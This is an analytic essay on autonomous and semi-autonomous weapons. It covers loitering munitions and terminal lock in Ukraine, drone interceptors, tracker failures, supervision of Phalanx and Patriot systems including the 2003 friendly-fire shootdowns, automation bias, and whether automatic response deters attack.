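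Britain kept the older ability. The *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) from MBDA, the missile's manufacturer, still lists a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once, alongside a laser mode and one that combines laser and radar. Whether a person picks the particular target therefore depends on which mode the crew uses.

### What brochures can reveal

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from 10 countries to find out how common such abilities had become. For each weapon, they recorded what its software could reportedly do and what role its operator had. They also studied how these weapons were used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

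All 24 munitions appeared to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertised most as having a person in the loop, and most as letting the operator call off an attack. At least eight seemed to have software that recognises targets or other objects. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. They concluded that the munitions appeared to have a "latent" ability to select and strike targets without further human intervention, even though manufacturers mostly presented a person's approval as necessary.

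They also found that the targets had changed. The early munitions attacked radars, but 14 of the 24 could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and makers promoted several for fighting in cities. The change makes it harder for a weapon to stay with the target its user meant, because few objects in a city emit a military radar signal, while thousands have roughly the shape and heat of a person.

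The study is seriously limited, as its authors acknowledge, because they relied on brochures, government statements, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. Makers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down when the United Nations takes an interest, as STM appears to have done. The figure of eight therefore counts claims and does not measure how often the software picks the right object. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

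The catalogue is also from April 2023, before many of the newer Ukrainian drones existed.

### Terminal lock in Ukraine

Terminal lock makes the user's intention much more specific, because the pilot picks one object. In an August 2026 Business Insider interview relayed by the news agency UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones can keep following a target after the operator loses control, and called this "very useful". Zhluktenko is a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment.

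A drone can also lose its connection without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive or sharp turn during an attack can break the connection. A crew using such a drone may therefore be unable to call off the last part of the attack.

The Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, which carried the same interview, cites The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module as an example of terminal lock. How long a drone flies alone depends on where the link fails. At 100 km/h, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from the target needs about 11 seconds to reach it. From 2 km away, it needs 72 seconds, which leaves much more time for a tracking error or for someone to walk up to the target.

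Zhluktenko has flown these drones, so his opinion carries some weight, but it is not a measurement. Companies' claims are weaker evidence because the companies want to sell the module. Independent measurements of hit rates with and without terminal lock are hard to find.

Any such comparison should include drones that have no lock. When one of these drones loses its link, it flies on without guidance and hits the ground or whatever is in its way. A lock that works most of the time may therefore bring the strike closer to the target the pilot chose, even though the pilot has less control in the seconds after the link fails than he would with a working link.

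Some drones reportedly do more than follow an object that a person has chosen. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine's account, some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed themselves when they detected their targets. This is more like a Brimstone missile in its self-targeting mode than a pilot clicking on a target. But a bomber parked on a military airfield is easy to recognise and stays in one place, so the planners could be fairly sure in advance what the drones would find.

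A road behind the front is a much less predictable place to search. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where it then searches for and identifies the target itself. The expert warns that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger Ukraine's own troops or civilians, and expects operators to remain necessary. Zhluktenko said that every system now in use keeps a person in the loop to a considerable extent.

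It is often impossible to tell from a weapon's description which of the two methods it uses. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry says the LITAVR drone's guidance system "identifies the target" and steers the drone to it. That could mean that the software chooses a target, or that it recognises the one a pilot has already chosen.

There is less evidence about Russian munitions. The Lancet-3 is the only Russian munition for which Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence. The long-range Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, flew to fixed coordinates and, according to analysts they cite, could not hit moving targets. These findings are from early 2023, and Russia has since developed interceptors that reportedly guide themselves at the end of their flight.

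### Drones that chase drones

Interceptors raise far fewer moral objections because nobody is aboard the drones they destroy. There is no crew who could surrender unnoticed or die without a person having considered their deaths. The case for letting software finish the pursuit is also stronger, since the interceptor may be protecting people the target drone would otherwise kill.

Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* describes the DroneHunter, a drone made by the American company Fortem and used in Ukraine. After a person authorises the hunt, radar tracks the target drone, software steers the chase, and the DroneHunter fires a net. In a 2021 test in Utah, a parachute attached to the net lowered the captured drone to the ground.

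Most Ukrainian interceptors destroy their target instead. In spring 2026, Philip Butterworth-Hayes listed more than 20 of them on the trade site Unmanned Airspace, along with Russian and other models. Human involvement varies. On the Ukrainian Zerov-8, software highlights and tracks a target while the pilot chooses the approach. The Latvian BLAZE locks on by itself but waits for an operator to confirm the attack. The Bagnet's makers say it launches automatically, flies until it can see its target, then rams it.

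The makers' figures give a rough idea of how long the final pursuit lasts. The table assumes that the software takes over as soon as it can detect the target, that the target flies at 200 km/h, and that the interceptor flies at its claimed top speed.

| Interceptor | Claimed detection range | Claimed top speed | Time to impact, head-on | Time to impact, from behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striker S | 300 m | 270 km/h | 2 seconds | 15 seconds |
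| Stalker | 500 m | 350 km/h | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Bullet | 600 m | 309 km/h | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Nightmare V3 | 800 m | 300 km/h | 6 seconds | 29 seconds |

These windows are short, and during most of them there is little else in the sky that the interceptor could mistake for its target. But the battery lasts much longer than the pursuit. The Bullet can fly for up to 25 minutes and some interceptors for 100, so an interceptor that misses may have plenty of time left. Its behavior after a miss matters more than the length of the chase. The pursuit ends if the interceptor returns to its crew or destroys itself somewhere safe, but if it starts looking for something else to chase, it has become a weapon that searches for targets.

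The most obvious risk is that an interceptor could hit a crewed aircraft by mistake. Azerbaijan's decoys in 2020 were biplanes that normally carry a pilot, so an aircraft's shape does not show whether anyone is inside. An interceptor would need other information, such as the aircraft's identification signal or the fact that the airspace is closed, but a light plane that strays into a war zone may send no signal and may have entered closed airspace by accident.

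Fortem has tested whether its software can distinguish drones from birds, and hostile drones from harmless ones. Its DroneHunter can warn another drone with lights and sirens, and treats one that keeps approaching as a probable threat. That inference is questionable, because a hobbyist several hundred metres away may not notice the warning or may have lost control of the drone. If the DroneHunter nets a harmless drone by mistake, the owner loses a camera, but Fortem is also developing a version that destroys its targets with munitions.

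People on the ground face a different risk, because whatever the interceptor hits comes down. A Shahed weighs about 200 kg and carries a warhead. If an interceptor disables one flying at 200 km/h at 3 km altitude, the drone takes about 25 seconds to fall and could travel another 1.4 km, ignoring air resistance. Over fields this hardly matters, but over a city the crew would have to weigh a crash in an unknown street against a strike on the drone's intended target. An area limit that kept interceptors away from built-up areas would help, if the drones came within range early enough.

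The published success rates do not show how often any of this goes wrong, because a drone counts as shot down whichever interceptor hit it and wherever it fell. Butterworth-Hayes, citing Ukrainian defence sources, reports that Ukraine shot down or suppressed 541 of the 556 drones (97 per cent) that Russia sent on 24 March 2026. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reported a much lower rate for Russia's jet-powered drones. Speed probably explains part of the difference, since an interceptor cannot catch a faster drone from behind.

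### How a pursuit goes wrong

Software that follows an object on video usually compares each new image with the object's earlier appearance and predicted position. It keeps updating its record of the object's appearance, because a truck looks different from above than from the side. If part of the background or a neighbouring vehicle gets into the record during an update, the software may slowly shift to the wrong thing while still reporting a good match.

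A drone is especially likely to switch to a similar object nearby when something briefly hides its target. Suppose two trucks drive along a road at 40 km/h, 50 metres apart, and a drone is following the one in front. Smoke hides both for three seconds, and each truck moves 33 metres. The front truck is now 33 metres past the place where the drone last detected it, while the rear truck is only 17 metres short of that place. Software that picks the match nearest to that place will switch to the rear truck, while software that predicts movement will look in the right place unless the front truck has braked or turned off the road.

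If a drone loses the truck its pilot chose and locks onto another from the same army, the mistake has little legal or moral importance. If the second vehicle is an ambulance, the pilot's careful choice has led to a strike on something he would never have picked. Designers present automatic reacquisition, the ability to find a target again after losing it, as an advantage against jamming and smoke, but each reacquisition is a new selection that no person makes. A cautious design would allow reacquisition only after very short interruptions, and otherwise steer the drone to a safe place or make it abort.

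A tight time limit reduces the chance of such a switch by shortening the flight. As an invented example, if a tracker had a 0.5 per cent chance of moving to the wrong object in any second, the chance of at least one switch would be about 5 per cent in 10 seconds and 26 per cent in a minute. The real chance is unlikely to be constant, since it jumps when targets cross paths or pass behind trees. When a weapon is searching for a target, by contrast, a shorter limit reduces correct and mistaken strikes alike.

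Decoys work by matching the target profile. An inflatable tank may have the right shape, and a heater can add the right temperature. Usually this only wastes a munition. Russia sends cheap decoy drones among its Shaheds to use up Ukraine's interceptors. Civilians are in greater danger when an army hides real weapons among civilian objects, because a crew that knows this may loosen the profile to avoid missing the weapons.

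Software can also fail in scenes unlike those its developers trained it on. The Brookings article lists a camera that fails in unusual weather, an algorithm that labels a tree as a person, and a program that misjudges distance. It also describes how researchers at McAfee fooled a Tesla into accelerating towards 85 mph by sticking a little tape on a 35 mph road sign, and how OpenAI showed that a system could mistake a piece of fruit for an iPod if the fruit had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it.

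Those tests date from about 2020, and vision software has improved a lot since then. They also tested recognition of still objects, whereas terminal lock has to follow one object through a dive. Academic tests of visual tracking are closer to this task. Researchers typically run the software on recorded video and score how well it keeps a box around the right object. But the people in the video are not trying to break the lock, and a high average score can hide a few complete failures, which matter most to people near the target. Tests of the trackers that armies put on munitions appear to be largely unpublished.

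### What data would settle it

The most useful figure would be the share of strikes that hit the object a person had picked. This differs from a hit rate, which is the share of drones that hit any vehicle. Suppose 100 drones without terminal lock hit 30 chosen vehicles and 1 other, while 100 drones with it hit 60 chosen vehicles and 4 others. An army that counted every vehicle would report that hits rose from 31 to 64, and in military terms the lock would be a success. But the share of strikes on the wrong vehicle would have roughly doubled, from about 3 per cent to about 6.

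To calculate this, an army would have to record what the operator chose, when the munition last received human input, how far it flew alone, and what it hit. The army would also have to include flights that missed or ended early. For weapons that search, the operator chooses no specific object to compare with what was hit, so the army would need to record the target profile and the area, then have someone judge whether a person with a clear view would have approved each strike.

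Even if nobody found a wrong strike in 300 flights, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Those flights would have to cover night, smoke, traffic and jamming, and a fair comparison would need flights without terminal lock in the same conditions. Someone other than the manufacturer should count the wrong strikes.

Collecting such data in wartime is difficult because the operator stops receiving video when the link fails, so the flights that depend most on the software leave the poorest record. Another drone may film the impact, but armies tend to publish their successes. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would require American weapons to record how they selected their targets. A loitering munition's recorder would usually be destroyed with it, so the munition would have to transmit the record before impact, over the same link that has failed.

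## Whether a person is fast enough to supervise, and what automatic response does to deterrence

Even a complete record of what a munition hit would not show whether anyone could have stopped the wrong strikes in time. Defenders of automatic response say that people are too slow to intervene during some attacks, because a missile arrives before a person can identify it. They also say that a defence that reacts immediately discourages attack. Armies have used automatic defences for decades, so there is a good deal of evidence about speed, but there is much less about deterrence.

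### Who fires a Phalanx, a Patriot or a sentry gun

The Phalanx is a gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. According to SIPRI, its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects whose speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. None of these checks shows whose aircraft it is. Guns of this kind seldom have "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio query that only friendly ones can answer. SIPRI assumes that such guns normally fire without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop them.

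The Patriot, an American missile system, protects a larger area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, thinks the mode suited Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly.

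Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences that fire by themselves under human supervision. Two years later SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. SIPRI's map also covers "semi-automatic" systems, which may need an operator's approval for each shot, so its higher count may partly reflect a broader definition. Neither count shows how often crews use the automatic mode.

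Sentry guns are different because they are aimed at people. Reports conflict about the SGR-A1, which Samsung developed for South Korea's border. According to SIPRI, the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, warned the person over an audio link and decided whether to shoot. It reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Scharre and Horowitz cite other reports that it could fire by itself under supervision. South Korea tried the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq, but never in the Demilitarized Zone, where the 1953 armistice forbids weapons. It had retired the gun by 2017.

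Israel also had an operator decide whether to fire its Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border, and every customer of the Super aEgis II did the same with that gun. The armies that bought sentry guns therefore seem to have had enough time for a person to decide.

### How many seconds there are

A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if there are several buttons to choose from. A supervisor also has to notice the threat, work out what it is and judge whether to fire. Published measurements of how long air-defence crews need for this are hard to find.

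The table shows how long different threats take to arrive. The detection distances for people are those that SIPRI reports for the Super aEgis II. The other distances and all the speeds are illustrative.

| Threat | Speed | Distance when detected | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at a vehicle | 300 m/s | 100 m | 0.3 seconds |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 900 m/s | 20 km | 22 seconds |
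| Attack drone | 100 km/h | 1 km | 36 seconds |
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 20 km | 67 seconds |
| Person running, at night | 4 m/s | 2.2 km | 9 minutes |
| Person walking, in daylight | 1.4 m/s | 3 km | 36 minutes |

A person doesn't have time to approve each shot at an incoming rocket. SIPRI cites an estimate that a vehicle defence with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, it could stop one fired from within 10 metres. All 17 models that SIPRI examined carry out the whole engagement without a person, although a crew inside the vehicle can switch them off. People therefore decide when to switch the system on, and who is nearby matters to that decision because many of these systems fire explosive rounds that could injure people next to the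 vehicle.

A single subsonic missile gives an operator more time. Britain's Rapier air-defence system reportedly needed 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, so an operator with a minute could probably check one target before launching. Checking many targets at once is harder. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets simultaneously, and an operator who spent only five seconds on each would need three minutes.

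Hawley severely criticises the automatic mode but accepts that crews need it against a large missile salvo. He warns that operators who trust the system too little can ruin the defence by holding it back. A crew could still approve a group of targets at once, for example everything approaching on a certain path for the next two minutes. That would be a human decision with a short engagement window and a narrow target profile, since few civilian objects fly at a ship at missile speed.

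### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In both cases somebody was supervising.

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A slower response would probably have saved both airmen, even though speed is supposed to be the advantage of automatic response.

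The British inquiry also blamed weak rules of engagement and classification criteria that were too loose for the known Iraqi threat. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reproduces the list of factors, which includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation". This seems to mean that the battery was working without its headquarters, not that software was running it, since FlightGlobal connects this factor with the battery's communications equipment. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a loss of power, though to the crew it appeared to be working.

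The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not shoot it down, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. This is presumably the incident in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

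About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18. Hawley explains that after the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order made the first available launcher fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considered unfair.

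The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's overall performance in that war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the board found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries received too little information from other air-defence systems. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control.

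A weapon can correctly identify nearly every friendly aircraft and still fire a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft when enemy targets are rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 flights. Yet Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among only 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. If there had been 100 enemy missiles and the same two errors, the share would have been 2 per cent.

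### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The attack on the Tornado looks like a clear example, but the soldiers responsible were also following their Army training, and an accident inquiry cannot separate bias from obedience. Because such an inquiry examines only failures, it also cannot show how often supervisors catch a wrong classification.

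An experiment could measure how much a computer's classifications bias crews' decisions to fire. Researchers would show all the crews the same radar tracks but give only half of them the classifications, a known share of which would be wrong. They would then compare how often the two groups fired at friendly aircraft. Boredom is part of the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews in the experiment would therefore also have to work long, dull shifts.

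Hawley argues that people are poor at watching for rare failures, and that they lose track of the situation when a machine does most of the work. They then need time to understand what is happening when they have the least time available. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's output, but as of 2017 similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

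*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. With the Patriot, however, experience of success made the Army more trusting. Both could be right, because crews probably learn when to doubt a machine by seeing it fail often, which years of success don't let them do. Armies would therefore have to deliberately show crews failures in training.

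People can also misjudge what a machine has detected correctly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. SIPRI recounts that the ship's Aegis system had correctly registered that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed a fighter was diving at them. Requiring human approval would not have helped, because a person approved the shot.

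### What an abort button is worth

An abort button prevents a wrong strike only if the operator notices the error, decides in time and can get the abort signal to the weapon. In an invented example, an operator catches 60 per cent of errors in time when a munition flies for several minutes, and the link works 70 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the button prevents 42 per cent of wrong strikes. If the operator has only ten seconds and catches 10 per cent of errors, the button prevents 7 per cent with the same link.

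Ten seconds may be too short for an operator to stop a mistaken attack. The operator might need four seconds to notice that the munition is following the wrong truck and three more to be sure. If the munition cannot turn away in its last three seconds, the command arrives just too late. If the link is jammed, only the limits set before launch still constrain the munition.

Christof Heyns made a similar point in a 2013 UN report that Scharre and Horowitz quote. He wrote that a supervisor's power to override may be limited in practice because machines decide too fast and the supervisor may lack access to the information they use. In such cases, he wrote, people are "de facto out of the loop".

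Scharre and Horowitz accept that supervisors of automatic defences may be unable to stop a first wrong engagement, but point out that they can stop the next one and can physically disable the equipment if the software fails or somebody hacks it. Both abilities are useful with a ship's gun that has plenty of ammunition, but not with a loitering munition, which strikes only once and is out of reach in flight. The long use of supervised ship defences is therefore weak evidence that people can supervise these munitions in the same way.

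### Why a response that nobody can stop might deter

A threat to respond discourages an attack only if the attacker believes that the defender will carry it out. A person might hesitate, or die before giving the order. If an attacker expects to gain G from an attack and to lose C if the defender responds, and puts the chance of a response at p, the attack does not pay when

p × C > G.

Suppose a response would make an attacker lose twice what it would gain by attacking. If the attacker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person will respond, it will attack, because the expected loss is 80 per cent of the gain. If it thinks an automatic response is 95 per cent likely, the expected loss rises to 190 per cent of the gain.

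This argument fits punishment much better than defence. If a Phalanx discourages attackers, it does so because their missiles will probably fail. An operator's ability to switch it off hardly changes that, as long as the attacker expects it to stay on. Sentry guns and mines laid as a barrier fit the argument better, because they threaten whoever approaches.

However, weapons that respond automatically also respond to false alarms. Suppose a border has 50 automatic guns, each of which mistakes something harmless for an attacker once in 1,000 days. One of them would fire by mistake about every 20 days. If operators had to approve each shot and caught nine errors in ten, a mistaken shot would happen about every 200 days. The other side might also take a mistaken shot for a deliberate attack and retaliate, which could start the fighting the guns were meant to prevent.

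Defenders of automatic weapons usually claim both that an operator can stop the weapon and that its automatic response deters attack, but the first claim weakens the second. An enemy who knows that an operator can always stop the weapon has some reason to hope that the operator will. Removing that ability makes the threat more believable but leaves the weapon unsupervised.

A deterrent with a time limit mostly delays the enemy. Soldiers chasing a patrol can't be deterred by mines they don't know about, and if they know the mines last about four hours, they can wait them out.

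The most extreme use of this reasoning is in nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes a proposal by two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffen, for a US "dead hand". Russia reportedly has such a system, Perimeter, which can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders appear to be dead. The reasoning is the same as for a sentry gun, but one error could be catastrophic.

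The Sasakawa Peace Foundation expects that machines will have to deter other machines as well as people. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes further and argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. That seems too strong for the weapons discussed here, because people still decide whether to send them. The prospect of losing an attack drone can deter its owner, even though the drone itself feels no fear. If the drone is cheap, the loss may be too small to deter anyone, however reliably an automatic defence shoots it down.

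### What wargames have found about escalation

RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore these questions in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Players set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, much as the theory predicts. But the speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. The report suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack on them would kill people and make a response more likely. It also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

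A separate game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution looked at American and Chinese drones in the Pacific. Breaking Defense reported that the expert players favoured adopting safety rules for uncrewed vehicles to lower the risk of collisions and escalation, even if China refused to do the same. This suggests the players thought restraint need not weaken deterrence.

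*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is closer to the weapons discussed here. It put 107 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China, where they chose whether a new AI weapon should fire automatically or only help with targeting. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to choose a response. The study was designed to compare human players with language models, so it is not a good test of automatic fire. The players also chose the setting themselves, so if those who chose automatic fire responded more aggressively, it might only be because aggressive players prefer it. Isolating the weapon's effect would require assigning the settings at random.

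Wargames can reveal a chain of events that planners had missed. Yuna Wong, the lead author of the RAND report, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads players to new insights. But a single game cannot show how likely those events are, because it could end in escalation whether 10 per cent or 90 per cent of such crises would escalate.

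War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, which control the conditions and repeat the game many times to test a hypothesis. Researchers would need about 90 games with automatic weapons and 90 without to detect reliably that such weapons raise the rate of escalation from 30 to 50 per cent, so 107 experts would not be enough even if each played alone. Players also know that nobody will die, and American experts who play Chinese leaders may misjudge how those leaders would act.

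The games therefore support the modest conclusion that fast automatic weapons can cause escalation nobody wanted. CNAS (2021) describes a larger version of this danger, in which combat becomes too fast for people to manage escalation or end a war. No game can establish how close armies are to that point. Little experimental evidence supports the claim that automatic response prevents attacks.

### Missiles and people on foot

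The speed argument is strongest for defense against incoming missiles, rockets and large groups of drones. The attacker determines how long the crew has to respond, and a crew that responds too late may lose the ship. An object's speed and path are also good evidence that it is hostile, as long as friendly aircraft stay out of the way. The argument is weaker for a single slow drone, because an operator may have half a minute to check what it is.

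The argument that a person is too slow to supervise is weakest when the targets are people on foot. A sentry gun that detects someone 3 km away gives its operator half an hour to watch, issue a warning and wait for a reaction. In woodland, the same person might appear only 50 metres away and reach the gun in 12 seconds at a run. But the sensor also has less time to gather evidence in that case, and because the gun is uncrewed, its operator can accept a risk in waiting that a frightened soldier in its place could not.

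Pursuit is different because a soldier who is running away, though he may still be a lawful target, is seldom about to kill anyone in the next few seconds. The operator's deadline comes from the munition's battery or an unreliable link, and the army that launched it chose to accept both limits. If the operator cannot decide before the battery runs out, the usual result is that the soldier gets away.
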